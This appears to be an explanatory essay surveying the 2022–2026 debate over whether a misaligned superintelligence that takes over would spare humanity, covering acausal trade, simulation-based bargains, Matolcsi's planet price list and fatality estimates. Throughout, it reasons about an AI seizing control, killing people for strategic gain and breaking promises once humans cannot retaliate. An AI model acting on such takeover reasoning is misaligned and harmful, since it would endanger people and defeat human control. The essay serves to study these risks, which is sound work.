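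One objection is that a misaligned AI will have no sense of honour, so it wouldn't reciprocate. Humans evolved a distaste for cheating because a good reputation is useful over time, and a general instinct was easier to evolve than one that appeared only when reputation was at stake. Training is unlikely to produce the same general instinct in an AI. Even humans often break promises when they are far stronger than the other side, as European settlers did when they broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

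*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* is more hopeful, since AIs may pick up from humans the principle that it is wrong to overthrow someone who has made a genuine offer of cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that weaker AIs may keep deals for such reasons, but they expect this to stop once an AI becomes superintelligent. It might then feel no more bound by its earlier promises than an adult does by a promise made at age four.

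The second reason is that a superintelligence gains nothing by keeping its word. Strategies such as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, work because the players will meet again. After a takeover, humans can't retaliate, so the AI is in effect playing the last round. Humans also couldn't have made its release conditional on its honesty, because they had no way to check, as with Soares's boxed AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans in this position to someone paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work, but a dealer who sees that the buyer can't check will offer a broken one.

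The best reply is that the AI may be dealing with someone better able to judge whether it would keep a deal. In the reciprocity argument, the AI makes no promise to the people who launched it, and the humans who would reward it have an aligned superintelligence to examine their stored copy of it. The supplement itself allows that an AI might keep deals with anyone able to tell whether it would. The reply also fits the causal deals above, where the AI usually acts first and humans reward it later, so the AI's honesty matters less than theirs.

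However, the reply makes present kindness much less important. If later humans can read the AI and would reward it for sparing its makers, it has a reason to spare them even without a promise, provided it gives weight to what happens in those other branches. If nobody would reward it, good treatment before its takeover gives an indifferent AI no reason to hold back. Promises made now help mainly by making it more likely that someone would reward the AI, or by making a young AI more confident of this.

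Despite their prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should keep any promise they make to an AI, whether or not it is conscious. They also think humans should avoid deals that rely on a superintelligence's honesty.

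## What surviving humans would get

If the bargain worked, humans would get whatever those offering the reward had chosen to reward. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi published a list telling a future AI what it would be rewarded for and how much. He asks for less than the best possible future. He mainly wants the AI to leave people alive on Earth, prevent other catastrophes with as little interference as possible, and let the next generation grow up, have children and go on improving the world.

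### The price list

Matolcsi sets the payments for leaving people alone, for saving only some of them or only their uploaded minds, and for improving life on Earth. The rows for killing a tenth and killing half of humanity use his proportional deduction for deaths during the takeover.

| What the AI does | Payment in planets |
|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alive and free on Earth | 10 |
| Kills a tenth of humanity, then leaves the rest free | 9 |
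| Kills half of humanity, then leaves the rest free | 5 |
| Kills nearly everyone, but leaves some people free for good | 2 |
| Kills everyone, but runs their uploaded minds in a virtual world | 2 |
| Leaves everyone free and also improves life on Earth | Up to 20 |

He would offer a reward for uploads only if his superintelligent advisers assured him that the uploads had experiences like those of the people they came from. An improvement would earn the bonus only if he later approved of it and the people living on Earth didn't really object. His examples are ending animal suffering in a way that doesn't bother humans much, and running a pleasant afterlife for the uploads of people who agree to it. He would judge such changes cautiously, deferring largely to what people in 2024 would have accepted.

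Under this list, the proportional payment drops to two planets once the AI has killed 80% of humanity. After that, the AI loses nothing by killing more people, as long as it leaves a few free or scans everyone's brain. Payers could fix this weakness by offering two planets for any lasting free population and awarding the other eight according to how many people survive.

The AI's choice also depends on how much more it would receive for leaving people alone than for scanning them, because keeping people alive on Earth may delay its expansion more. By Ord's figures, each second of delay loses the AI almost 10,000 planets, counting one planet per star. The eight extra planets for leaving people alone would make up for less than a thousandth of a second. If humans win as often as they lose, and payers raised the top payment to one ten-millionth of their universe while keeping the same proportions,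 the difference would make up for about 400 years of delay, or eight years if aliens are also expanding. Payments that large could make it worthwhile for the AI to keep people alive.

### What the bargain leaves out

The bargain gives people little protection during the takeover. An AI that killed half of humanity would lose five planets. If the reachable universe has 10²² stars with one planet each, the AI would still gain from the killing if it raised the AI's chance of winning by more than one in 2 × 10²¹. If the top payment were raised to one ten-millionth of a universe, the AI would still gain if its chance of winning rose by more than one in 20 million. To deter an attack that killed half of humanity and raised the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, payers would have to offer more than 2% of their universe.

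A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay thought that misaligned AIs might well spend a tiny share of their resources on what living humans want, but that the result could still look terrible to most people. In the commenter's example, hundreds of millions die in the fighting, and the AI then quickly rounds up most of the survivors and lets them choose between being frozen and being killed.

Even if nobody died, humans would lose nearly everything beyond Earth. They would also live under the AI's supervision, because Matolcsi's terms require it to stop them from wiping themselves out with new technology. They would be free only within limits set by the AI, and they couldn't remove it from power.

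How bad this is depends on what people hoped humanity would do with the universe. Habryka considered the loss of humanity's future vastly worse than the deaths of a few billion people, which he compared to undoing a few decades of population growth. Another participant wasn't sure most people would agree if humans eventually controlled Earth and the solar system. The same participant thought an AI takeover seemed worse than human extinction from something like a pandemic, because primates or similar animals would then very likely evolve another civilization, which the participant felt better about than the AIs.

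### Ways of keeping people alive

An AI that wants the reward has a reason to keep humans alive in whatever way uses the fewest resources and still satisfies its trading partners. Leaving people where they are takes the most restraint. The commenter who proposed moving everyone to a space station suggested a simulation as another option, with happiness and immortality to make up for the inconvenience. People on the station would have survived by any ordinary standard, but they would have lost their homes and the natural world. Matolcsi's terms require that people live freely on Earth, so an AI that moved them couldn't count on the full ten planets.

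Scanning brains would take even fewer resources. Habryka thought the AI might make quick scans and revive humanity a few years later, but he would be surprised if it left living people alone. Another participant agreed that killing everyone and keeping scans would greatly reduce what the AI gave up, but added that "people obviously don't want this."

Whether a scan saves anybody depends on what makes someone the same person over time. People who identify with their memories and character could see revival as waking up somewhere new, but for those who identify with a living body, the AI has killed them and replaced them with a copy. Matolcsi offers only a fifth as much for uploads because the common-sense part of his morality favors keeping people physically alive. Wei Dai pointed out that traders who care about physical continuity would have a reason to trade for people's bodies instead of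 just rescuing their minds.

Soares imagined an even weaker form of survival, in which someone wakes up in a simulation chamber and hears that kind aliens rescued them. This person has the same genes and childhood as a doomed person, but their histories split many years earlier. Soares conceded that it is easier to argue that such a person will exist, but he thought it would be dishonest to tell the doomed person that they therefore wouldn't really die.

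If an AI spared humans only when 20 quantum coins all landed heads, people would survive in about one branch in a million. Those awaiting the toss should expect to die, even though the deal would satisfy a trading partner who wanted only some of their counterparts to live.

Matolcsi's simulations would discourage an AI from using coin flips to spare humans only one time in a million. The AI would kill the humans in nearly every simulation and earn its ten planets in only about one in a million. If its returns are linear, this policy is worth a millionth as much to it as always sparing humans. The coin flips help the AI only if those rewarding it give the same total however few branches contain survivors, or lack the resources to save humans in more branches.

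One commenter doubted that anyone with consistent values would want what the scheme would secure, which is one Earth per misaligned AI for a billion years. If people want at least one society like theirs to continue, a large enough universe will contain one anyway. If they want as many as possible, those offering the trade should create more such societies and not stop after a billion years. The commenter suspected that people deeply feel that only one copy of them exists, even while reasoning from theories that imply otherwise. But Matolcsi wants the AI to spare the particular people in danger, which neither a distant copy of their society nor a new one would achieve.

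If Matolcsi couldn't avoid making the humans in a simulated takeover conscious, he would give them an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly would eventually be glad to have existed. He acknowledges that some people don't believe this could make up for every harm.

### Telling the AI what humans want

Soares argued in 2022 that even people who could tell that an AI would keep its word would still need to know what it had promised. In his example, humans who want diamonds explain that a diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others in a tetrahedral pattern, and the AI replies that they have left far too much unspecified. They might ask the AI to make them smarter and then consult them again, but it would have to know which ways of making them smarter would preserve their values.

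Training on examples might not help. Suppose people label outcomes "good" or "bad", and sometimes label a bad outcome "good" because it looks good. An AI could infer from those mistakes that "good" means whatever people would label "good". Asking for what is really good therefore requires solving outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goal. This is part of why Soares thought that people able to verify such a bargain wouldn't need it.

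One reader objected that a superintelligence would know what the humans had intended, probably better than they did. The reply was that a system trained on labels learns what the labels actually refer to, even if people meant something else. Another reader thought the AI could promise to learn later what humans meant, since the hard part was making it care.

Matolcsi answers that a reward from a trading partner gives the AI a reason to act on what humans want even if it doesn't care about them. During training, the AI learned to predict which actions would earn approval. Predicting which actions a trading partner would reward is the same kind of problem, but harder because the AI has never dealt with such a partner.

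The party rewarding the AI also judges the result, with help from an aligned superintelligence. It would therefore be much harder to fool than the humans Soares was considering, who had to check the promise themselves and might approve of something that only looked good.

This answer works fairly well if the AI's trading partners only want it to leave people alone. The AI doesn't need a theory of the good life to predict that turning Earth into a factory will lose it what they offer. Some cases are still difficult, such as whether it may stop a war or how far it may restrict research that could produce a rival AI. One reader of Soares's essay thought that specifying which actions would break a deal was about as hard as building a friendly AI. But the AI can stay well clear of doubtful cases, because treating one planet generously takes few resources.

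The AI must also write its promise into its own code so that later versions keep it. Matolcsi admits that this basically means solving alignment, but the task would fall to the AI instead of humans, and he would let it take as long as it needed.

Asking the AI for a good future is much harder. To earn the bonus for improvements, a young AI would have to predict what people far wiser than anyone it has met would approve of. If a successful improvement earned it ten more planets but a failed one lost it the basic ten, it should attempt only improvements it thought more likely than not to succeed. Many uncertain improvements would then never happen.

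Matolcsi's most ambitious request is that a survival-seeking AI build a human-aligned successor. He says he has no clear answer to what "human-aligned" means, but expects that humanity's descendants will have one and that the AI can work out what it would be. The AI would have to predict their answer correctly without being able to ask them. Soares's objection still mostly applies here, because predicting what those descendants would call aligned requires answering much of the question that alignment researchers are trying to answer now.

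Soares thought even a very small gift could go badly for people. He imagined the AI leaving humans a few kilograms of matter that runs a virtual world, where everyone immediately gets exactly what they wish for and most soon go mad. He expected that people wouldn't actually get even that, because the AI would misunderstand the request and make something worthless. On Earth, the AI can leave most things as it found them, but a virtual world has to be designed, and each choice is a chance to misjudge what humans want.

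### Whose wishes count

All this assumes that the simulators want roughly what Matolcsi wants. He expects an AI to believe that whoever is running its simulation has principles similar to his, not that he is running it himself.

Well-meaning aliens in an insurance pool might still request something that harms humans. Soares gave the example of aliens who trade for each human to have freedom and a budget of wishes, "in a way that many humans fail to survive." Their own AI would serve alien values, so they would have to study humans carefully to avoid such mistakes, and they might not think it worth the effort.

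Wei Dai warned that some other buyers may have a frightening morality. Such a buyer would have the most freedom with stored scans of people, since it could choose where to run them, how to change them and what they would experience.

When people ask what to expect after a misaligned AI takes over, Soares tells them "oblivion". If they insist that nobody can experience being dead, he tells them to expect "some weird shit". He expects humanity's friends to be "few and far between" among the bidders for human minds.

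## How the 2022–2024 dispute went and what odds people give

Soares wrote his 2022 essay in answer to people such as Will Eden, who had suggested on Twitter that a paperclip maximizer might, for game-theoretic reasons, leave humanity a few stars or galaxies. But most of Soares's examples were about half the universe, and the two sides misunderstood each other about the amount for years.

Greenblatt later complained about the switch. He agreed that decision theory gives an AI no reason to hand over a large share of the universe. But he thought Soares had not refuted the more modest claim that a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. As Greenblatt read the essay, Soares returned to small amounts only at the end, where he almost admitted they were plausible.

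Trade with other branches came up only in the comments on Soares's essay, when a reader asked about neighbouring branches where humans had solved alignment. Soares doubted that survivors there would be able or willing to give anything in return, though he didn't rule it out. Two years later, Matolcsi was baffled that Soares had spent the essay on weaker proposals when he knew about this one and had grudgingly granted that it might work.

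Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the belief Soares was arguing against. About fifteen years earlier, Dai and Yudkowsky had argued about whether smart players should cooperate with less smart ones in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and Yudkowsky had said they should. This seemed to imply that humans should "cooperate" by building an unaligned superintelligence, which would then cooperate by treating them well. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant less smart players that could still simulate their opponents faithfully, which humans can't do, and apologised for the confusion.

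### The 2023 exchange

In his next essay on the subject, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares set trade aside and asked why an AI truly indifferent to humans would destroy them. He answered that living things are a source of energy, that Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun, and that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival.

Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he put the chance closer to 50% than to 99%. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against keeping them alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist, or on treating fictional characters well. Christiano counted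 trade and evidential cooperation among the possible sources of a small preference for keeping humans alive. He thought humans were more likely to die because AIs were fighting one another, because a weak AI needed to kill people to win, or because an AI had plans for Earth in particular.

Soares confirmed that he hadn't thought much about the question. Evidential cooperation had looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it. He wasn't highly confident that humans would be denied a small future in an alien zoo, or on a computer made from an asteroid, but he thought such a future mattered little compared with the loss of everything else. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to build an optimized imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing us.

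### September 2024

In September 2024, Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that superintelligences would not spare Earth even a little sunlight. A few days later, Matolcsi posted *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He had considered calling it "Contra Soares on simulation arguments", and he took the word "bamboozle" from one of Soares's headings.

In his first reply, Soares misread the argument and objected that an AI would do better by seizing its whole universe than by accepting a small reward in a small fraction of reality. Greenblatt pointed out that the AI would keep the whole universe except for one planet. Soares apologised and gave a new list of objections, chiefly about how few survivors there would be and how many rival bidders. The two then discussed aliens and the insurance pool, and Greenblatt called the discussion productive when they stopped.

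Another reader objected that anyone with vast resources and a friendly superintelligence is already out of danger. Matolcsi explained that the humans who succeed would use their resources to help those who fail, and the reader admitted to skimming the post.

Soares and Matolcsi could not agree on whether payers could find a real AI to pay. Frustrated, Matolcsi offered a $100 bet, to be settled by one or three judges whom both trusted, who would read either the thread or a four-paragraph summary. Soares agreed to stake $100 on his answer to the puzzle of the two AIs, one of them in a simulation. While they were drafting the terms in private, Soares changed his mind and dropped the argument, so no judge ruled on it. Matolcsi thought that having to write statements for outsiders to judge had achieved more than all their comments, and he recommended the method to anyone caught in an endless debate.

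The concession was a narrow one, since Soares still thought the scheme came down to selling humans to nearby aliens.

### What each side took the other to deny

Habryka read the 2022 essay as saying that game theory can't make anyone more optimistic about AI, since only people who solve alignment can trade to save others. Matolcsi and Greenblatt didn't dispute this. They made a compatible claim, that somebody may solve alignment and make that trade, and that an AI in our world might then spare people.

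Matolcsi had read the essay as saying that, if alignment fails, no trade or simulation will save readers and their families. He predicted that a poll would show most readers had understood it the same way, which was a stronger claim than Habryka took from it. He was also annoyed that the essay had become the most prominent post on the subject, and that Habryka had praised it and sent it to many people. Habryka agreed that a section on trade between branches would have made the essay clearer, but he thought its central argument was sound.

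The two sides also had different traders in mind. Soares's point that humans can't check an AI's promise is a strong objection to a trade made by people today, but a weak one to a trade made by their distant successors, whom Matolcsi was writing about.

They also used the word "die" differently. If an AI stores people's brain scans and may later sell copies to aliens, Soares thinks "the AI kills us all" describes the event pretty well. Someone who expects to wake up from such a scan could agree with his forecast but reject that description.

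### Whether "everyone will die" needs a caveat

The dispute over public statements began in the comments on the 2023 essay. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and said most people care far more about whether that happens than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter wrote that if the claim was false, it was "deceptive rhetoric", and no better than a climate activist saying that a missed emissions target would soon kill all of humanity.

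Soares accepted part of this. He agreed that it would be misleading to say humanity will die if he meant that humans would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He saw no need to mention stranger possibilities, such as aliens restoring the dead. He pointed out that most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet they warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

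Matolcsi raised the matter again in 2024. By his account, Soares and Yudkowsky were telling people that AIs were more than 90% likely to kill their children. One of Soares's objections to the bargain was that successful humans would find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi wrote that if this was his real objection, Soares should also tell people that promising one billionth of humanity's future resources could make those deaths much less likely, and that he preferred not to promise it. Matolcsi respected utilitarians who care mainly about the far future, but thought they should stop appealing to people's fears for their children. He asked anyone who put the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80% to either stop saying so or explain what was wrong with his argument. He thought they could still truthfully warn parents of a fairly big chance that their children would die.

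Greenblatt wanted a general norm that anyone who debunks bad arguments should explain the limits of the debunking, particularly if a stronger argument sounds similar. He thought Soares had broken this norm in both of his essays, and Yudkowsky had broken it in his essay on sunlight.

Soares said he was often happy to add that aliens might buy someone's brain-state, but he wouldn't do it every time. He compared requiring this caveat to insisting that all advice about seat belts mention the possibility that nobody can really die. Habryka similarly argued that people who control part of the multiverse could trade to prevent almost any particular harm elsewhere, so the same reasoning would count against every specific prediction of harm. He considered "literally everyone you know dies" a more accurate summary than one in which multiverse trades might save some people. He thought listeners who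 heard that the AI might leave them alone would miss how much they had lost.

Greenblatt suggested saying that an AI takeover has a high probability of killing billions. Habryka thought this was far too weak because it left out the loss of humanity's future, so Greenblatt added that a takeover would end humanity's control over that future.

The seat-belt comparison works fairly well for stored brain scans, since Soares regards being turned into one as a kind of death. It doesn't fit the outcome Matolcsi hopes for, in which people go on living on Earth with their families. Those people would still be alive, so it is reasonable to leave that outcome out of a warning only if it is very unlikely.

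### How Greenblatt reaches his figures

Greenblatt gave the most detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. He counts uploading people without their consent as death if they would still object after thinking it over.

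| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people, if the expansion doesn't cause extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. This adds about 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to about half.

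Acausal trade enters Greenblatt's calculation under industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and suffices. He then improves the odds a little, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large.

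The 85% combines the AI's own preferences, acausal trade, simulations, evidential cooperation and ordinary trade with aliens. Greenblatt doesn't say how much each contributes. If acausal trade accounted for ten of those 85 points, removing it would lower the 70% to 60%.

One reader of the notes gave separate odds for each motive. These were 1% for the AI caring about humans because of its training, 1% for trade with branches where humans solved alignment, and 5–10% for aliens, whether the AI trades with them acausally or meets them later. The commenter thought surviving branches would be too sparse to offer much, and that aliens would need a very particular kind of kindness, one that wouldn't treat a trillion happy beings elsewhere as making up for the loss of humanity. These figures put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10–15%. After Greenblatt's allowance for motives that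 aren't enough, the chance that a small motive saves people is at most 12%.

### Other estimates

Greenblatt had given rougher numbers under the 2023 essay, putting the chance that a misaligned takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50% and the chance that it kills everyone at two thirds of that. He later lowered his estimates to about 40% for killing more than half of humanity and 20% for killing more than 99%. His reasons included trade of both kinds, evidential cooperation and the possibility that AIs would be slightly nice.

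In the 2024 discussion, the commenter who identified the aligned AI as the one providing compensation gave three probabilities for acausal routes. Insurance had a 30% chance of saving humanity to a substantial extent, if no route requiring fewer resources had already done so. Something like evidential cooperation had a 15% chance, and schemes that look similar but differ in important ways had 10%. The three shouldn't be added, because the first is conditional and the commenter didn't say how much the others overlap with it.

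| Who | Estimate | Assuming | Acausal trade alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% that billions die | An AI takeover | No |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% that more than 99% die, 33% that everyone does | A misaligned takeover | No |
| Greenblatt, later revision | 40% that more than half die, 20% that more than 99% do | A misaligned takeover | No |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 35% that insurance matters, or 20% on Soares's view of the danger | Kind civilizations aren't already paying enough | Yes |
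| Commenter on Matolcsi's post | 30% for insurance | A misaligned AI, and no cheaper rescue | Yes |
| The same commenter | 15% for something like evidential cooperation, 10% for similar schemes | A misaligned AI | Yes |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Half of people die, 25% chance of extinction | A misaligned takeover | No |
| Commenter on Greenblatt's notes | 1% for trade with other human branches | A misaligned takeover | Yes |
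| The same commenter | 5–10% for aliens | A misaligned takeover | No: includes aliens met later |

Soares gave no percentage in these exchanges. His best guess is still oblivion.

In 2024, Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 35% and understood Soares to put it at about 85%. Christiano gave 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one. Multiplying Greenblatt's 35% by his later estimate of a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover gives about a 9% chance that a misaligned takeover wipes out humanity.

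None of these numbers comes from data or a worked-out model of other civilizations. One critic compared the theorizing about acausal trade to particle physics before 2012, when physicists rightly expected to find the Higgs boson but also wrote thousands of papers on accompanying particles that were never found. Matolcsi himself thought it quite plausible that an AI would give such arguments little thought, decide that simulations and acausal trade aren't real, and kill everyone.

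### Who has moved since

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, has kept to its public message that AI could wipe out humanity. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) introduces AI as an extinction threat, and Soares and Yudkowsky called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he answered "yeah", if people build it with anything like today's methods and understanding.

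Greenblatt still finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He wrote his 2025 notes to argue with someone more optimistic than he was, then saw that they also applied to the debate about the book. His estimate of extinction fell modestly, from about a third in 2023 to a quarter, but he changed his definitions of death in between.

John Clark Levin answered those notes in 2026 with a much more pessimistic estimate in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. Levin gave a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures don't assume a takeover. If one happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That fits the other figures if takeovers account for the first two outcomes, which total 37%, and the second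 kills about half of humanity on average.

Levin doubts that a misaligned AI would calmly compare the value of human lives with the galaxies it loses through delay. For instance, a physics experiment might overturn its understanding of the world and lead it to kill everyone, even if that meant great losses and risk to itself. Offering it planets would then do little to restrain it.

Both Greenblatt and Christiano think the exact odds should make little difference to what people do. Greenblatt wrote that moving from 25% to 90% expected deaths probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much. Christiano considered the risk to billions of lives unacceptable at 10%, 50% or 90%, and thought that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance.
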